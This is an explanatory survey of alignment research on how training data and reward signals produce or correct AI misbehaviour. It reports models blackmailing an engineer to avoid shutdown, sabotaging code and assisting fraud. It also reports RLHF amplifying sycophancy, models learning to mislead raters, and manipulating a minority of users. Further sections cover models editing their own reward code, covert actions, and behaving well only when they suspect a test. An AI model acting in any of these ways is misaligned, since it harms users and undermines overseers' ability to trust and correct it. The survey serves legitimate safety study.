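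Access to tools may be enough to expose failures that don't appear in text-only use. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models with and without tools on identical prompts and rules, and reports that models that followed the rules in text broke them when given tools.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) described fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal only through a harmful act. Many models committed the act, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure in Claude 4 to its safety data, nearly all of which were chats without tools. In the paper's experiments, models became better behaved during reinforcement learning, which counts against the alternative explanation that the rewards had taught the behaviour.

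They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took the harmful action in three scenarios.

| Extra training data | Harmful actions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios, with the right action | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the scenarios with reasons | About 1% |
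| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

Training on the transcripts in the second row cut the failure rate by only a third, even though every transcript showed the right action in a scenario much like the test. One partial explanation is that the model wrote these transcripts itself, and the researchers removed those in which it misbehaved. When a model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own output, the gradients cancel on average, because the model already gives each response the probability with which it appears in the sample. The only training signal therefore came from removing the failures. Answers that the model would not have written have larger gradients and also contain something new for it to learn. The last step in making the advice data was to rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and omitting this step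 raised the rate of harmful actions to 19%.

Training on scenarios close to the test lowered the measured failure rate but did not improve the results of a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The advice data improved the audit results, even though they contained no tools and the user, rather than the model, faced the dilemmas. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary harmful requests, the model improved slightly faster on the agentic tests, although the tools were of no use for those requests.

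Agentic failures persist in newer models. In 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

### When the reward favours the failure

More varied data can't correct a failure that the reward model scores as good. If the reward model scores the bad response higher than the good one, the reward gap R in RLHF's weight, p(1 − p)R, is negative. Every step then makes the failure more common, and the increase is greater when the weight is larger in magnitude.

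Sycophancy is the best-studied example. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. They prove that when RLHF changes the policy only slightly, the rate of agreement changes in proportion to p(1 − p) times the gap between the two groups' average rewards, where p is the rate of agreement before RLHF. The factor p(1 − p) is also RLHF's weight in the two-response model. If the policy almost never agrees with the false belief, a reward that favours agreement therefore increases the rate very little.

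In the two-response model with a KL penalty of strength λ, complete training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(gap/λ), where the gap is the reward for agreement minus the reward for correction. The table applies this to a policy that initially agrees 20% of the time, with a reward difference of 0.1 favouring either agreement or correction. In the last column, the reward favours agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on the rest.

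| Penalty λ | Agreement where the reward favours it | Agreement where the reward favours correction | Average over all prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 3% | 25% |
| 0.02 | 97% | 0.2% | 34% |

With the strongest penalty, agreement with false beliefs doubles on a third of the prompts, but the average across all prompts barely changes. With a weaker penalty, the policy agrees with nearly every false belief on that third, and good behaviour on the other prompts is not enough to offset this.

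The 35% figure is realistic. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a false belief held by the user, and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several responses to each prompt from a chat model and kept the one with the highest reward. With more samples, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This experiment selected among samples without training the model, but a model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from.

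The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. If the reward model fits the raters exactly, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that agreement wins. A few very strong preferences can therefore outweigh many weak ones. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time against nine corrections out of ten and 1% of the time against the tenth, raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher for correction.

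DPO trains on the same labels. If 60% of the labels on similar pairs favour the flattering answer, DPO with β = 0.1 eventually multiplies that answer's odds by 58. A method that gives extra weight to pairs the model ranks opposite to the label would reach that increase faster. Saturation helps here because it limits how far bad labels can move the policy.

It is less clear how often human labels favour flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that selecting responses with Claude 2's reward model gave more sycophantic results than selecting with a version designed to avoid sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds a weaker pattern in three large preference data sets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average,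 but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data therefore seem to reward flattery only in some cases, which fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that the reward favoured correction on most prompts.

They also derive a penalty on agreement with false beliefs, which is the smallest change to the reward that would stop RLHF from increasing sycophancy. In the two-response model, the penalty equals the reward gap. Applying it requires detecting such agreement, and a detector will miss some of the subtler cases.

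### Wrong answers that look right

Raters can also approve a failure because they don't notice it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers and another trained on general preferences. For programming, they rewarded solutions that passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how their raters checked programs. People then judged 250 outputs from each model, with three minutes per question and ten per program.

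| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case after training, but accuracy barely improved. The raters spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on those from before training, so they weren't careless. The trained models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments, and their wrong programs were harder to read.

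Wen and colleagues also ran RLHF with a reward for true correctness. The model's answers became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, rather than RLHF itself. The programming result is the weaker of the two because it relies on ten student raters and a reward that the researchers designed.

In this experiment, training replaced easily spotted mistakes with mistakes that raters accepted, because the reward penalised the first kind and favoured the second. A developer who watched only the approval rate would have seen steady progress. Another round of training on labels from the same raters would reward even more of the errors they had missed.

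### Harm aimed at a few users

The two causes can also occur together. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage these users even when they were only 2% of the total, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It used details of users' backgrounds to tell the two groups apart.

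Saturation probably contributes to this result. In the two-response model, RLHF's weight on the 98% shrinks as the policy learns to treat them well. Its weight on the 2% grows as harmful encouragement becomes more common, until the policy gives it half the time. The correction that spreads from the majority therefore fades as the push toward harmful encouragement gets stronger. KTO's weights follow a different curve, so saturation can only be part of the explanation.

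Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety data into the training data. Even when it made up 75% of the mix, the harmful behaviour hardly decreased. Scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the safety data had worked. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in one setting it replaced an obvious failure with a subtler failure. All the users were simulated, and real users may reward harmful advice less consistently.

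### Corrections that spread

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether correcting a mild failure also corrects a severe one. The researchers trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming the score, starting with political flattery. In the final task, which was held out of training, the models could edit the code that computed their own reward, and they occasionally did. Training the models to stop gaming the earlier tasks made this tampering less common but didn't eliminate it. Williams and colleagues point out that the tampering was very rare even after a curriculum designed to produce it, so there was little room to measure an improvement.

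Much broader evidence comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model that received the same amount of training on standard data alone, the new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that were not part of the training, and significantly worse on three. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

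In another run, the 5% was all conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks with no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. No coding example had directly trained the model not to cheat, so the correction must have spread from the health conversations.

The gains depended on the reward. The original reward produced significant gains on seven of ten representative tests, but when Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten. More frequent refusals don't explain the gains. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat, but among prompts that both models answered, the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

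Health advice and coding must produce more similar gradients than their subject matter suggests. One explanation is that a model learns many characters in pre-training and later training strengthens the traits of one of them, so a reward for honesty about medicine also favours honesty about code. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for shared traits in the test scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. A single factor explained 28% of the variation between tests, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance, but the average correlation between two tests was only about 0.1. Good behaviour seems to have a common component, but most of what each test measures is specific to that test.

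Developers may be able to influence which behaviours a correction extends to. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains models on documents about their intended values before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then generalise to different values, depending on the documents used.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

A model that behaves better in tests may only have become better at recognising them. This possibility makes one of the largest recorded improvements hard to interpret. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert actions before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's fell by a similar factor, though rare but serious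 failures remained. After training, o3 also wrote more often that it might be in a test, in 4.5% of runs compared with 2.3% before. When the researchers varied this belief, the model acted covertly less often if it thought it was in a test than if it didn't.

If the figures come from comparable runs, the 2.2-point rise in stated awareness of being tested can explain at most 2.2 points of the 12.6-point improvement. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and nobody knows how often this happens.

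A model is less likely to mistake real users' prompts for a test. Of Jagadeesh and colleagues' 53 tests, 16 used data from real conversations with users. The new model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may have recognised more of the other tests as tests, or the real prompts may have left less room for improvement. Either way, at least part of the correction carried over to ordinary use.

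*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) argues that such evidence can never be enough. The paper compares a policy that always follows a rule with one that follows it only where someone would notice a violation. Neither is penalised in training, so penalties can't favour the first. The second earns more reward on tasks that it can complete only by breaking the rule unnoticed. Researchers still record what happens in a test designed to look unobserved, so the test can reveal the second kind of policy but can't prove that a model doesn't have one.

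The first part of the argument is correct, and amounts to saying that a failure outside the data has no weight of its own. But it doesn't follow that a model is as likely to learn the conditional policy as the unconditional one. How likely each is depends on how far corrections spread, and Baum and colleagues accept that a model's learning biases could favour either policy. For example, always following a rule is simpler than working out each time whether anyone would notice a violation.

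Their claim about unnoticed violations fits the evidence better. Corrections spread widely in OpenAI's experiment, and in GPT-4o when the chat examples came last. Neither study deliberately rewarded the failure elsewhere at the same time. Corrections spread poorly when some of the data kept teaching the failure in a recognisable context, as with the mixtures of chat and insecure code, or the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. The sleeper agents are an exception, because corrections spread poorly even though their later safety training did not reward the flawed code. But their earlier training had taught them to treat the two years differently, which probably left the two cases with too little in common for a correction to spread from one to the other.

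Developers can therefore reduce the problem by looking for where training rewards the failure. Baum and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, so that it gains less from breaking a rule to finish the task. They expect this to reduce violations but not eliminate them. For rules that must always hold, such as a ban on transferring money without approval, they recommend removing the model's ability to take the action.
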